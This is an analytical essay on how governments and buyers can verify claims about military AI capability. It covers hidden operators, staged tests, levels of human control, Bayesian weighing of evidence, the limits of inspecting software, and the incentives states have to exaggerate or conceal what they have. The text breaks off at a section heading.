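# Verifying claims of military AI capability

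## What a capability claim says and how it can be false

Armed forces and their suppliers regularly announce that artificial intelligence lets a drone find and hit tanks without a pilot, or lets a program break into a computer network unaided. Others then have to decide how far to believe the announcement, such as a defence ministry about to buy the system or a neighbouring state about to plan its defences around it. Verification here means collecting and weighing evidence for or against the announcement.

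A capability claim is a statement that a system can do a given task under given conditions, at a given rate of success and with a given amount of human help. The state, armed force or company that makes it is the claimant, and whoever checks it is the evaluator. Few announcements include all these details. "AI-powered strike drone", for example, is hardly a claim, since no event could show it to be false. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report on how AI developers could back up what they say, calls a claim verifiable only if it is precise enough to be falsifiable, and observes that claims about AI development are often too vague for outsiders to assess. Evaluators therefore spend much of their early work turning slogans into testable claims. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military uses of the technology, recommends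 dropping the word "AI" from such debates as far as possible and naming the exact system and its use instead. News coverage that only repeats a press release adds no evidence for a claim, and the survey remarks that journalists often seem to echo the marketing of Palantir, an American data-analysis company, without further scrutiny.

### The parts of a claim

Suppose a company announces a small attack drone. It says the drone finds and hits armoured vehicles in daylight and under radio jamming, succeeds in nine attacks out of ten, and needs nobody at the controls after launch, and that 2,000 are in service. The number in service is strictly a fact about the army, not the drone, but a government needs it for planning as much as the rest. The facts in this invented case are as follows.

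| Part of the claim | Announcement | Fact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Finds and hits armoured vehicles | It hits them; a person finds them |
| Conditions | Daylight, under jamming | Daylight on open grass; nobody has tried it under jamming |
| Success rate | Nine in ten | Nine in ten, on that grass |
| Human help | None after launch | An operator marks the vehicle on a screen and software steers the last 400 metres |
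| Number fielded | 2,000 | 2,000 on order, 150 delivered |

Every film of this drone striking a tank could be genuine, and an audit of the test range's records would confirm the nine-in-ten figure. A buyer who checked only the films and the records would be satisfied.

The false parts of the claim are also connected. The operator marks the vehicle through a data link, the radio, satellite or cable connection that carries commands and video between a machine and people or other machines. Jamming targets that connection. If the drone needs a person to mark the tank, it probably fails under jamming too, and an evaluator who discovers the operator has evidence of this without a jammed test flight. Wood and colleagues classify software that handles only the final approach, or takes over when the connection drops, as "last mile targeting", and they treat it separately from systems that are autonomous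 throughout an engagement. Sales material can easily blur this distinction.

### Ways for a claim to be false

If a system has a hidden operator, the claim about how much human help it gets is false, but the other claims about it may still be true. The operator usually controls the machine by teleoperation, which means from a distance through a data link. A drone controlled this way still flies and hits its target, so a spectator on the range sees the same thing they would see if the whole claim were true.

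In a scripted scenario, nobody steers the machine, but the organisers set up the test so that it has little to do. For example, they park a tank at coordinates already loaded into a drone, leave the tank's engine running so that it stands out against cold ground in the infrared camera, and put out no decoys. The drone then appears to recognise the tank, but it is mostly navigating to the stored coordinates.

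A company can mislead without staging anything by releasing only its successes. If it flies forty attacks, hits with twenty and releases the films of those twenty, each film is accurate, but together they suggest that the attacks rarely fail. Viewers can learn almost nothing about the success rate without knowing the number of attempts. Editing can also make an individual clip false. A cut can remove the seconds in which an operator took over, or join one drone's approach to another drone's explosion.

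A claim can also be false because the claimant stretches an honest result beyond what was tested. A model's accuracy usually falls when the conditions it meets in use differ from those of the data it was trained or tested on, a problem engineers call distribution shift. A drone trained to recognize tanks from summer photographs may do badly with tanks under snow and netting. Stretching results this way may well be the most common fault, since it takes only optimism about how the system will perform in new conditions, not dishonesty.

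Finally, the system may not exist. There may be a casing, a rendered video or a contract, but no working software. There are historical examples of both rigged tests and faked software.

### The Wizard of Oz method

Hidden operators are far older than computers. The Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine of 1770, had a person concealed inside it. The term "Wizard of Oz" comes from a respectable research method. Around 1980 J. F. Kelley, a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins University, wanted to build a calendar program that would accept ordinary typed English from people who had never used a computer. *An Iterative Design Methodology for User-Friendly Natural Language Information Applications* (1984) describes his procedure. At first there was no language software, and Kelley sat in another room and supplied every answer himself while the participants believed that a program was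 replying. He used what they typed to write a rough language processor, which fifteen more people then used. Kelley stepped in where it made mistakes and enlarged its dictionaries after each session, so he had less and less to do. Six new participants then used the finished program without his help, and he took his performance figures from those six alone.

The program's success rate depends heavily on what counts as failure. The six people stored 87 appointments. If only wrongly stored appointments that nobody corrected count as errors, there were three, and the program scored 97 percent. The score falls to 86 percent if errors also include mistakes that users noticed and fixed, entries that the program abandoned, and confusions that it cleared up by asking a question. One of the abandoned entries was a date range typed in the style of "July 15 to 29". This was a small example of distribution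 shift, since no earlier participant had written a date that way and the dictionary did not cover it.

The name comes from L. Frank Baum's novel, in which the great wizard turns out to be an ordinary man behind a curtain. Kelley's laboratory also had a real curtain, he recalls in his essay *Wizard of Oz (WoZ)* (2018). He told participants that he would be next door watching the printout, but not that he might be answering them or that a second terminal showed him every keystroke. Kelley calls such concealment a "low-level deceit" and hopes that experimenters always disclose it in the debriefing. He also recounts a favourite anecdote about a supposedly fully automated pizza truck with a driver hidden in a box over the passenger seat.

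In a Wizard of Oz demonstration, an unseen person does some or all of what the machine appears to do. Both researchers and fraudsters can hide this person during the session, but researchers tell the audience afterwards and don't report the person's performance as the machine's. The demonstration becomes deception when the claimant drops those two safeguards. The buyer has then watched something like Kelley's opening sessions but believes it was like his closing ones. Evaluators can rule out a hidden operator only if they have some control over the site and its radio links.

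### How much the human does

Autonomy is a system's ability to carry out a stated function, such as choosing a target, without human input after it has been started. A system may be autonomous in one function but not another, as when a drone navigates on its own but a person chooses the target.

Teleoperation, in which a person steers and fires, is at one end of the scale. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) sets out the standard American policy names for the steps beyond it. With a human "in the loop", the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Examples are a drone that waits for approval of each strike and a fire-and-forget missile that homes on a target its crew picked. With a human "on the loop", the system selects and attacks targets while an operator watches and can stop it. With the human "out of the loop", the system selects and engages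 targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. These categories depend on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the machine is. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that some autonomous weapons use no AI, so "it uses AI" and "it is autonomous" need separate evidence.

Actual systems do not fit neatly into the steps. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes autonomy as a spectrum and finds no accepted benchmark for deciding whether a machine is a fully autonomous weapon. The invented drone is an in-the-loop weapon while its operator marks the tank. If an update lets it choose its own tank whenever the link drops, it occupies two places on the scale, and a film of the impact looks the same in either case. Anews notes that in actual wars, too, public information does not always establish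 how far people were involved in a particular attack.

There is also no single agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, though governments have come closer to one. In September 2026 the 128 states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers, adopted a text that Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* (2026) describes as non-binding. According to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek news report, the text covers one or more weapons that can together identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The American wording uses "select and engage" without "identify", and the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) records two years of debate among the negotiators over whether to include that word. The chair of the talks called the result a "working characterization",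 according to an automatic United Nations transcript, and Türkiye put on record that it was without prejudice to future understandings. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in November the same states gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument and left open whether it will be binding.

The chair's explanations matter more to an evaluator than the disputed verb "select". A system falls under the text because of what it "is capable of", whatever its designers intended. A commander who picks out a particular formation has chosen the target, but one who orders an attack on a class of objects and lets the system determine which to hit has not. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by AWS*, argues that people always narrow the field of possible targets beforehand, so even a genuinely autonomous weapon never fully automates identification or selection.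 Sari would look instead at how operator and system divide the work. That seems the better question for verification, because evaluators can answer it with logs and tests, which cannot settle what "select" means.

### Who checks, and with what access

The buyer usually has the most access. A ministry can write trials into the contract, open the hardware and withhold payment. It can also insist on an operational test, in which typical users rather than the developer run the system in realistic conditions. According to the Congressional Research Service, American policy requires autonomous weapons to be tested in realistic environments against adversaries who adapt.

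An ally gets what the claimant chooses to share, such as briefings, a place at an exercise, or perhaps a test report with pages missing. It can ask for more but cannot compel an answer, and pressing hard reduces goodwill.

A rival's intelligence service works without cooperation. It relies on spies, captured wreckage and national technical means (a state's own satellites, sensors and signals interception). It sees little of the software, but it sometimes sees things that nobody arranged for it to see, such as a failed flight, which an ally being briefed rarely sees.

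A treaty inspector has only the rights the treaty grants. No such treaty exists yet for autonomous weapons, but states are already discussing limits on inspection. Türkiye stated that nobody should read the September text as requiring states to share source code or training data. An inspector's evidence must convince other governments as well as the inspector because, as Brundage and colleagues note, no authority above the states can force a violator to comply.

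These evaluators look for different things in the same drone. The buyer cares about the success rate, so a drone that hits its target four times in ten is a bad purchase. The rival may still have to prepare for it. An inspector using the September characterization could count it as an autonomous weapon however poorly it shoots.

### Proving presence and proving absence

One success proves that a system can do a task at all, provided that the evaluator has ruled out ways of faking it. Measuring how often the system succeeds takes many attempts.

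Showing that a system lacks a capability is much harder than showing that it has one. A state that says its drones cannot attack without approval may let inspectors watch a hundred strikes, each with an operator pressing a button, but the drones could still have a software setting, switched off for the visit, that skips the button. A claimant who wants to look harmless can also fail a test on purpose, whereas no one can make a drone hit a tank by pretending. The September characterization depends on what a system is capable of, so an inspector who wanted to clear a weapon under it would have to show that the capability is absent.

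### How much a piece of evidence counts

Evidence counts in favour of a claim only as far as it is likelier to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. In the form that statisticians use, known as Bayes' rule,

odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false).

Suppose that of 1,000 claims like the drone company's, 300 are real and 700 are staged. An evaluator should initially put the chance that any one of them is real at 30 percent. Each claimant then gives a public demonstration. Real systems succeed in 90 percent of demonstrations, because machines sometimes break, and staged ones succeed in 80 percent, because a competent stage crew seldom fails. That gives 270 real successes and 560 staged ones. After seeing a successful demonstration, the evaluator should put the chance that the claim is real at 270 ÷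 830, or about 33 percent, which is only three points higher than before.

Suppose the show is replaced with a test that real systems still pass 90 percent of the time but fakes pass only 5 percent of the time. Out of the same 1,000 claims, 270 real systems and 35 fakes pass, so belief that a system that passes is real rises from 30 percent to about 89 percent.

Nearly all of that gain comes from the fact that fakes pass only 5 percent of the time. If the test were so hard that real systems passed only 60 percent of the time, a pass would still raise belief in the claim to about 84 percent. An evaluator with limited money should therefore spend it on making fakes fail, even if real systems then perform less well. Repeating the same demonstration helps very little, because a trick that worked once will probably work again.

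The same arithmetic applies to claims that a capability is absent. Suppose the 30 percent is now the chance that a state has a forbidden attack mode, and that an inspection would detect an existing mode half the time and never raise a false alarm. If the inspection finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 18 percent. If the inspection would detect the mode 95 percent of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 2 percent. Only a perfect inspection could lower it to zero.

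People will disagree about the starting probability. A sceptic who starts at 10 percent reaches 67 percent after the strict test, while the first evaluator reached 89 percent, though both multiplied their odds by 18. The least certain input is the rate at which fakes pass. Nobody knows this rate for a new test until somebody has seriously tried to cheat, so an evaluator who wants to rely on a figure like 5 percent would do well to pay a team to try cheating.

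## Why software is harder to check than visible hardware

How often a false claim goes undetected depends largely on what the evaluator can observe. A navy that claims forty destroyers has to put forty to sea, where rivals can photograph them. But if an army claims that its drone can find its own targets, photographs of the drone in flight won't show whether the software works.

In "The AI that Wasn't There", her 2020 essay in Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues' *Policy Roundtable*, Missy Cummings, an engineer then at Duke University, argued that claims about superior AI are much harder to verify than Cold War naval progress. Other states could see ships on the high seas and in foreign ports, which gave them concrete evidence. AI is software, and a spectator cannot easily tell a working system from a Wizard of Oz demonstration. A state might therefore gain from acting as if it had advanced AI,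 since rivals could spend heavily on copying or countering something that does not exist. Cummings compared this to China's use of balloons that imitate incoming missiles so that the defender wastes interceptors on them.

Her examples of faking are all civilian. They include call-centre workers who posed as transcription software and people who posed as calendar-scheduling chatbots. These resemble Kelley's experiment, except that users weren't told afterwards that a human had done the work. Her low estimate of what AI could do is also out of date, which if anything makes the evaluator's job harder. In 2020 someone who dismissed every grand claim about military AI would usually have been right, but that rule is much less reliable now that AI does a good deal of what sceptics then doubted.

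Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, add that a history of misleading claims, in which companies concealed the people doing the work, makes it hard to validate what states really have. They base this history on a news report about a shopping app whose "AI" was workers in the Philippines. They cite Cummings for the point about software, so the two papers amount to roughly one argument. Neither documents an army hiding operators behind a military system. An army plainly could do so, but a shopping app is poor evidence of how often armies do.

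The argument that software is harder to check than visible hardware has four premises: the same airframe can carry very different programs, a program can change in minutes, nobody can tell how well it performs by reading its code, and a military model can be identical to a commercial one. Each premise is true to some extent, but each has exceptions that an evaluator can use.

### One airframe, different programs

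Lamberth and Scharre (2023) point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that a "smart" weapon may look much like a "dumb" weapon of the same kind. Onlookers may see a vehicle's sensors but not the algorithm that interprets their data. Suppose the drone company from the earlier example builds three drones with the same wings, camera and antenna. One has a good target recogniser, one has a recogniser that confuses tanks with tractors, and one depends on a human pilot. Finding a radio receiver would not identify the piloted drone, because an autonomous drone would normally carry a receiver too, so that its crew could call it back.

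A maker's description of a weapon may not help much in checking what its AI does. In 2019 the Israeli company Rafael disclosed a bomb with what it called deep-learning target recognition. Horowitz and colleagues note that the bomb uses AI only in the last stage of guidance, to home in on a target somebody has already defined.

Still, a drone's hardware limits what its software can do. A drone with no camera, radar or other sensor cannot recognise a tank, whatever software it runs. A small battery cannot power the processors that a very large model needs. If the drone has no antenna and trails no cable, nobody is steering it after launch. An evaluator who can open the casing may therefore be able to refute a claim in an afternoon, but the inspection could never confirm that the recognition software works well.

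### Programs that change after the inspection

Lamberth and Scharre observe that where the difference between a permitted weapon and a banned one lies in software, a state could update the software after inspectors leave. This is far quicker than building another missile or a uranium enrichment plant. Buyers have a related problem, because the drones they receive may not run the software version described in the trial report if, for example, the trial was in March and delivery is in September.

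Software is also harder to check because it can be copied. A state that agrees to give up a program could delete 2,000 copies and still have the program if it kept one. A state can also obtain a model by copying it, without building anything that a satellite might photograph. Meta tried to limit access to its language model LLaMA, for example, but somebody leaked it on an internet message board.

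Replacing software quickly is an advantage only if the new software works. In 2007, twelve American F-22 fighters were flying from Hawaii to Japan when an unexpected software condition crashed an on-board computer as they crossed the International Date Line. Navigation, fuel and communication systems failed. The case appears in *Closing the Software Understanding Gap* (2025), a report by the American cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and two Pentagon research bodies. An air force that loads untried software just before a war risks the same failure in every aircraft at once, because they all run the same software.

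The premise is strongest for a mode that engineers have already written and tested and need only switch on. A state that wants such a mode in reserve has to test it first, and flight tests are visible. Lamberth and Scharre also discuss devices that would alert inspectors to any change in the software, but they regard inspections as a weak option until such a device works.

### Why reading the code is not enough

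An engineer with good drawings of a rocket can use its fuel mass, empty weight and engine performance to calculate roughly how far it will fly. There is no comparable way to use a neural network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, to calculate how often it will recognise a tank under netting. That rate depends on the distribution shift, meaning how much battlefield images differ from the training pictures. Cummings reproduces an experiment in which an image recogniser, shown a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire truck from unusual angles, gave them labels that nobody could have predicted by reading its weights, including punching bag, parachute and bobsled.

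Even simple code can be wrong in ways that someone reading it would miss. Khlaaf and Myers West describe an Israeli algorithm that predicted how many civilians an attack might affect. It counted the people in an area using data from nearby phone towers, but did not account for phones that were switched off or out of power, or for children without phones. A programmer could check every line and find no bug, because the fault was in assuming that the number of phones detected reflects the number of people present, which is unreliable in a city at war.

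CISA and its co-authors describe a broader problem that affects conventional programs as well as AI. They use "software understanding" to mean the practice of building and assessing software-controlled systems to verify that they are functional, safe and secure in normal, abnormal and hostile conditions. The "software understanding gap" is the difference between the software that manufacturers can build and the software that they can understand in this sense. The agencies attribute the gap to decades in which investment in producing software grew faster than investment in analysing it. NASA's *Closing the Software Understanding Gap* (2026), a short summary for the agency's staff, describes the gap as still widening.

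The owners of American weapons and power grids rely on substitutes for full inspection of software. They accept suppliers' assurances about secure development, monitor the software in use, and ask for lists of its components. The agencies consider these measures helpful but insufficient for national security systems. Suppliers often describe components vaguely or omit them, and evaluators then skip parts that matter. The agencies also quote a government audit which found that Pentagon testers routinely discovered mission-critical vulnerabilities in weapons under development, and that the department probably knew of only a fraction of the total.

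These owners are examining their own equipment, with contracts and budgets to help them, so a foreign inspector would presumably do worse. However, the document is a call for more research money, and some of its authors would be natural recipients. It also deals mainly with unnoticed defects and planted functions, and hardly at all with exaggerated performance, so it bears mostly on claims that a capability is absent. A hidden attack mode is the kind of behaviour these owners admit they cannot rule out. A buyer checking a success rate of nine in ten has less need to understand the code, because they can fly the drone forty times and count the hits.

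Formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a program has a given property for every possible input, are also a better way to analyse a program than reading it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has started ten programmes on such methods in twelve years. In principle, engineers could use them to prove that a drone's control code never releases a weapon without first receiving an approval message. They could not prove that the drone recognises tanks, because nobody has a mathematical definition of what a tank looks like in an image. Code analysis may therefore help check the part of a claim that concerns human help, but checking the success rate still requires trials. Even a proof that the code requires an approval message would not show that a person sent it, because a script could send the same message.

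### Civilian and military uses of one model

Heavy guns and armour distinguish a warship from a freighter. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) use "distinguishability" to mean how easy it is to tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. They combine it with integration, which is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need to look closely when distinguishability is low, but high integration makes close inspection dangerous for the host because inspectors will also see much that has nothing to do with the treaty.

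Vaynman and Volpe compare 24 technologies by how easily military uses can be distinguished from civilian ones and how widely the technology is used. Warships are easy to distinguish, and the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited them without inspections because intelligence services could recognise a battleship under construction. Nuclear plants are hard to distinguish, since the same equipment can make reactor fuel and material for bombs. But nuclear technology has few other uses, so states could admit inspectors without exposing the rest of their forces. By the 1970s, satellites were both hard to distinguish and widely used, and repeated talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be hard to limit for the same reasons, and they suggest that states regulate what military systems do instead of which ones a country has.

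Armies already use commercial models. Khlaaf and Myers West report that Israeli forces have used general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications in Gaza. The same model can summarise office meetings and sort intercepts, so an inspector who compared a civilian copy with a military one might find identical files. A copy becomes military through the data people feed it, the software around it and the decisions they make from its output.

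Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection on future AI that is much more general than today's, also finds traditional arms control poorly suited to AI. It proposes an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian applications, though members would still need some way to check one another.

Lamberth and Scharre are less pessimistic. They agree that a ban on all military AI is unworkable, but think states could verify limits on some uses, mainly by regulating things that outsiders can see. For instance, states worried about swarms of small anti-personnel drones could prohibit all armed small drones, whether or not they use AI. Cold War treaties set a precedent by limiting whole classes of missile, because a rule against only the nuclear-armed ones would have been harder to verify. This approach considerably narrows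 the disagreement with Vaynman and Volpe, since it limits airframes directly and AI only indirectly. But the ban would also cover piloted drones, and armies that depend on cheap ones seem unlikely to agree to it.

Capability claims about a shared model are easier to check because evaluators can often obtain the model and test it. Khlaaf and Myers West had no access to Israeli military systems, but they could cite published research on how poorly general-purpose models handle Arabic. An army may have retrained its copy, so public results are only a first estimate of how well the military version works, but outsiders usually have even less evidence about a secret missile.

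### Counting bombers and counting algorithms

Governments have faked hardware too. In 1953 an American military attaché saw a new Soviet long-range jet bomber, which NATO named the Bison, at an airfield south of Moscow. Pictures of it from the 1954 May Day air show had an enormous effect on American intelligence analysts, according to the CIA's history of the U-2 spy plane (1992), partly because the aircraft did not derive from a Western design. At a July 1955 show, the Soviets flew the same ten Bison and Bear bombers past the reviewing stand six times, according to the specialist blog Arms Control Wonk (2012), though other accounts give different numbers. A spectator who took each pass for new aircraft would have counted sixty. Analysts extrapolated production rates from these sightings, and the US Air Force later claimed that the Soviet Union had almost 100 Bisons. The supposed Soviet lead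 became known as the bomber gap.

Between 20 June and 10 July 1956, U-2 aircraft made eight flights beyond the Iron Curtain, five of them over the Soviet Union. Their photographs of nine long-range bomber bases showed no Bison bombers. Based on this evidence, the White House turned down Air Force requests for additional B-52 bombers.

The dispute ended only for the few people allowed to see the film. When the CIA began issuing lower figures in November 1956, it could not reveal their source, and some members of Congress suspected that somebody had adjusted either the old estimates or the new ones to suit a budget. Empty bases also did not in themselves mean that the Soviets were not producing the bomber, as the Cold War Museum's *The Impact of U.S. Aerial Reconnaissance during the Early Cold War (1947-1962)* cautions. Counting parked aircraft could not reveal their performance either, and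 the Bison's range fell well short of what its designers had intended.

Even so, counting bombers worked far better than watching the air show, because a bomber can be in only one place at a time and needs a long runway, and even a large country has a limited number of those. Neither limit applies to an algorithm, and an army can copy one file to 2,000 drones, so counting copies reveals almost nothing.

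Outsiders can count only the equipment and activity around the algorithm. Training the leading models takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks, as Lamberth and Scharre point out, and installations of that size draw a lot of power. Chip counts are a much poorer guide to small programs. The computing needed to reach a given score on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. That is twelve halvings in nine years, so training that would have occupied about 4,000 chips in 2012 would have needed one such chip by 2021. Running a finished model takes much less computing than training it. Developers could probably build a competent tank recogniser in an ordinary office.

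Test ranges are more informative for weapons of this sort. A company that knows its drone hits nine times in ten has flown it many times against vehicles set out as targets. Simulation can replace some of those flights, but hardly all. If a rival has watched the company's range for a year and seen six flights, the claimed success rate is probably a guess. Hidden operators also leave traces, because a hundred piloted drones flying together need about a hundred pilots and a hundred data links.

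### A missile, a drone and a targeting program

The table compares what an outside evaluator can learn about three kinds of weapon technology. Telemetry, in the first column, means the measurements a missile transmits about itself during flight.

| | Ballistic missile | Attack drone | Targeting program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What outsiders can see | Body, launcher, test launches | Airframe, camera, antenna, test flights | Perhaps the building that houses the computers |
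| What they can count | Launchers and launches | Airframes, control stations, crews | Strikes, without knowing which ones the program proposed |
| What they can measure | Range and speed; more if they can read the telemetry | Speed, endurance, radio traffic | Very little without access to the program |
| What stays hidden | Type of warhead, reliability | Who or what picks the target; accuracy in new conditions | Error rate; how far people check its proposals |

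A missile that lands 5,000 kilometres away has a range of at least 5,000 kilometres, and no hidden operator could have added to it. Observers can verify a drone's speed and endurance in the same way, but not whether its software chose the target, because a hidden operator could have chosen it.

The visible result of a targeting program, such as the Lavender system that Israel has used in Gaza, is a strike by an ordinary aircraft or gun. The crater looks the same whether a program proposed the target, an analyst did, or an analyst approved the program's proposal after a few seconds. To calculate the program's error rate, an evaluator would need to know who was at each location and what the program had proposed, including the proposals that officers rejected. Journalists and investigators can sometimes establish who was there, but they need the army's records to learn what the program proposed.

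## Why states and companies exaggerate or hide what they have

An army knows far more about its own drones than its rivals do. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why simply telling them rarely works. War causes losses on both sides, so there is usually a peaceful bargain that both would prefer. In Fearon's example, two states dispute something worth $100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would cost each of them $20. War is therefore worth $30 to each state (half of $100, minus $20), and both should prefer any split that gives each of them more than that.

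Disagreement about military strength can prevent the bargain. For example, one state may have a working drone swarm that its rival thinks is a stunt. The owner puts its chance of victory at 90 percent, so it wants at least $70. The rival puts its own chance at 60 percent and wants at least $40. Together they want $110, but there is only $100 to divide. If the rival believed the swarm worked, it would expect to lose money by fighting and would accept a small share. This gives the owner a strong reason to tell the rival about the swarm, but a state without a swarm has the same reason to claim one.

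In Fearon's formal model, a state can announce anything it likes, without penalty, before its rival decides how much to demand. Whatever its real strength, the state will choose the announcement that leads to the smallest demand. The rival knows this, so it learns nothing from the announcement. An exception is a state that expects many similar disputes, which may tell the truth to protect its reputation.

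His historical example is the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders were almost certain of winning and refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chance of winning at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved its army, but it could not use this knowledge in the negotiations. The Russians had no reason to believe Japan's claims about its own strength, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

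### Signals and indices

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Robert Jervis distinguished two kinds of evidence, signals and indices. Snyder's *Robert Jervis* (2000) describes signals as cheap to send, and indices as too costly or too integral to what the state is to fake. Snyder matches the pair with what theorists now call cheap talk and costly signals. The match is loose for capability claims because cost alone proves little, since a state can spend a fortune on a parade of empty casings. Fearon's stricter condition is that the signal must be costly in a way that might make a weaker state unwilling to send it.

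A video of a hundred drones attacking a column of tanks is a signal in Jervis's sense, because an army with a hundred concealed pilots can film it for about the same price as an army with a working swarm. If the footage is genuine, it also contains one index, since the army must own a hundred drones that fly.

A test before foreign observers can show what a drone swarm can do, depending on who controls the test. If the observers place the target tanks that morning and jam the radio links, the drones need the claimed capability to hit them. If the host arranges everything, the observers learn no more than they would from a video the host made.

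The pass rates from the earlier example show why a state with a fake swarm would avoid the strict test, which 90 percent of real systems and 5 percent of fakes pass. If being believed is worth 10 points and failing in public loses 5 points, a state with a real swarm can expect 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5 points from inviting observers. A state with a fake can expect 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 5 = −4.25, so it declines. It would put on a scripted show that 80 percent of fakes pass, because there it can expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7.

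An evaluator can't treat every refusal of a strict test as an admission that the claim is false, because a state with a real drone swarm may also refuse, to keep the swarm's weaknesses secret.

Even good evidence may not convince the people who assess it. Yarhi-Milo argues that perceptual biases and organisational interests influence which indicators of a rival's intentions observers find credible, and expects political leaders and intelligence agencies to differ. If the argument also holds for capabilities, an air force that wants new fighters will accept claims about a foreign drone swarm more readily than the finance ministry will.

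### What states show, hide and inflate

Some military capabilities, unlike a new tank, may not work at all once a rival knows about them. Green and Long (2017) call these "clandestine" in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make the submarines quieter. A spy ring gave the secret away, and the Americans needed years to recover some of the ability. A state has no good way to use such a capability for deterrence, because rivals aren't deterred by something they don't know about, don't believe an announcement without proof, and can learn from a demonstration how to counter it.

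Green and Long suggest that policymakers ask how unique a capability is and how easily a rival could counter it. After Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepts of Soviet air-defence conversations to expose Moscow's lies. The interception method was useful but hardly unique, and the Soviets would have found it expensive to change their procedures and encryption. Washington gave no hint of CANOPY WING, a programme for disrupting Soviet command systems that East German intelligence sources described. The Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses it relied on fairly easily, so Washington kept it secret. In *Conceal or Reveal* (2019), Green and Long later concluded that states are more likely to signal a capability if they may be able to duplicate it and if the adversary's ability to respond is in doubt.

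A state can sometimes show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that stealth aircraft were real while apparently feeding them false technical details. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth. Part of this account comes from someone who helped plan the deception, so it may overstate the deception's success.

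Applied to military AI, the two questions give rough predictions.

| System | Could the owner replace it? | Could a rival counter it cheaply? | Likely choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thousands of drones with software for the final approach | Yes, factories make more | No, every vehicle needs protection | Show |
| Tank recogniser | Yes, by retraining it | Yes, once the rival knows which netting confuses it | Show the hits, hide the model and its failures |
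| Program that finds submarines in sonar recordings | Hardly, if it depends on rare data | Perhaps, by changing how submarines move | Hide |
| Swarm without radio links, still in development | Nothing to lose yet | Nothing to counter yet | Inflate |

Cyber tools, which lose much of their value once shown, belong with the submarine program.

A state or company gains from exaggerating when a rival's belief helps it now and nobody can check the claim for some time. A state that fears invasion has more reason to exaggerate than one planning a surprise attack, which gains from looking weak. Jensen's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* lists compensating for battlefield weakness as one reason states reveal secret capabilities in a crisis. A sudden unveiling may therefore mean that the war is going badly for the state that made it.

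A state may also want its rival to overreact. A real capability helps but is not essential. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* describes disclosures that provoke competitors into paying for defences against something they only partly understand. Its cases include the B-2 bomber and the Homing Overlay Experiments, missile-defence tests for which American officials also prepared a deception plan.

Secrecy weakens checks at home too. Green and Long quote an American wargamer who called secret systems "magic pixie dust", because players have to trust that the systems will perform without learning how they work. Green and Long's main concern is poor planning, but an exaggerated claim could also survive for years inside the government that paid for it if the few officials who know the details also run the programme.

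### The transparency dilemma

A state that wants a rival to believe its tank recogniser works could invite the rival to bring its own camouflage nets to the test. If the drones still hit most of the tanks, the rival will be convinced, but it will also learn which of its nets worked best.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, study this dilemma in arms control, where a state has to prove that it is not building something. Monitoring must reveal enough to catch cheating without giving the monitoring side too great a military advantage, and sometimes no level of access does both. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) gives the example of a state that has to reveal where its bases are to prove that it keeps no banned weapon there.

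In Coe and Vaynman's model, a cheating state's arms programme succeeds in a given period with probability λ, and monitors detect the attempt with probability τ. Everyone learns of a success at once, so the chance that cheating comes to light is

λ + τ(1 − λ).

If λ is 10 percent and τ is 20 percent, the chance is 28 percent. If inspections raise τ to 80 percent, the chance rises to 82 percent. The assumption that success reveals itself suits a missile that needs a test launch, but it suits software poorly because an army can finish a new attack mode without telling anyone. Without that assumption, the chance is τ, and monitors need even more access to reach the same assurance.

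Iraq is the most damaging example of a misleading refusal. Coe and Vaynman argue that after the Gulf War, Saddam Hussein's government had nothing to hide but obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow it. The inspections never reassured other states that Iraq's weapons programmes had ended, which contributed to the war of 2003. Britain resisted inspections between the world wars because they would have exposed how weak its forces were.

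In the Perry World House collection, Vaynman and Volpe warn that inspections could expose proprietary algorithms, training data and deployment patterns. This conflict between verification and secrecy is probably worse for AI than for most weapons, because AI's military and civilian uses are both widespread and hard to tell apart.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, adds that a monitored state must consider what a rival could infer from stored data with future tools. Daley is writing about limits on AI training runs, but the point applies to weapons tests. Footage of a drone trial that reveals little today might expose a blind spot in five years. A cautious state will therefore show observers less. This leaves the observers with more doubts, so they ask for more access, which makes the state even more cautious.

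### What sellers gain

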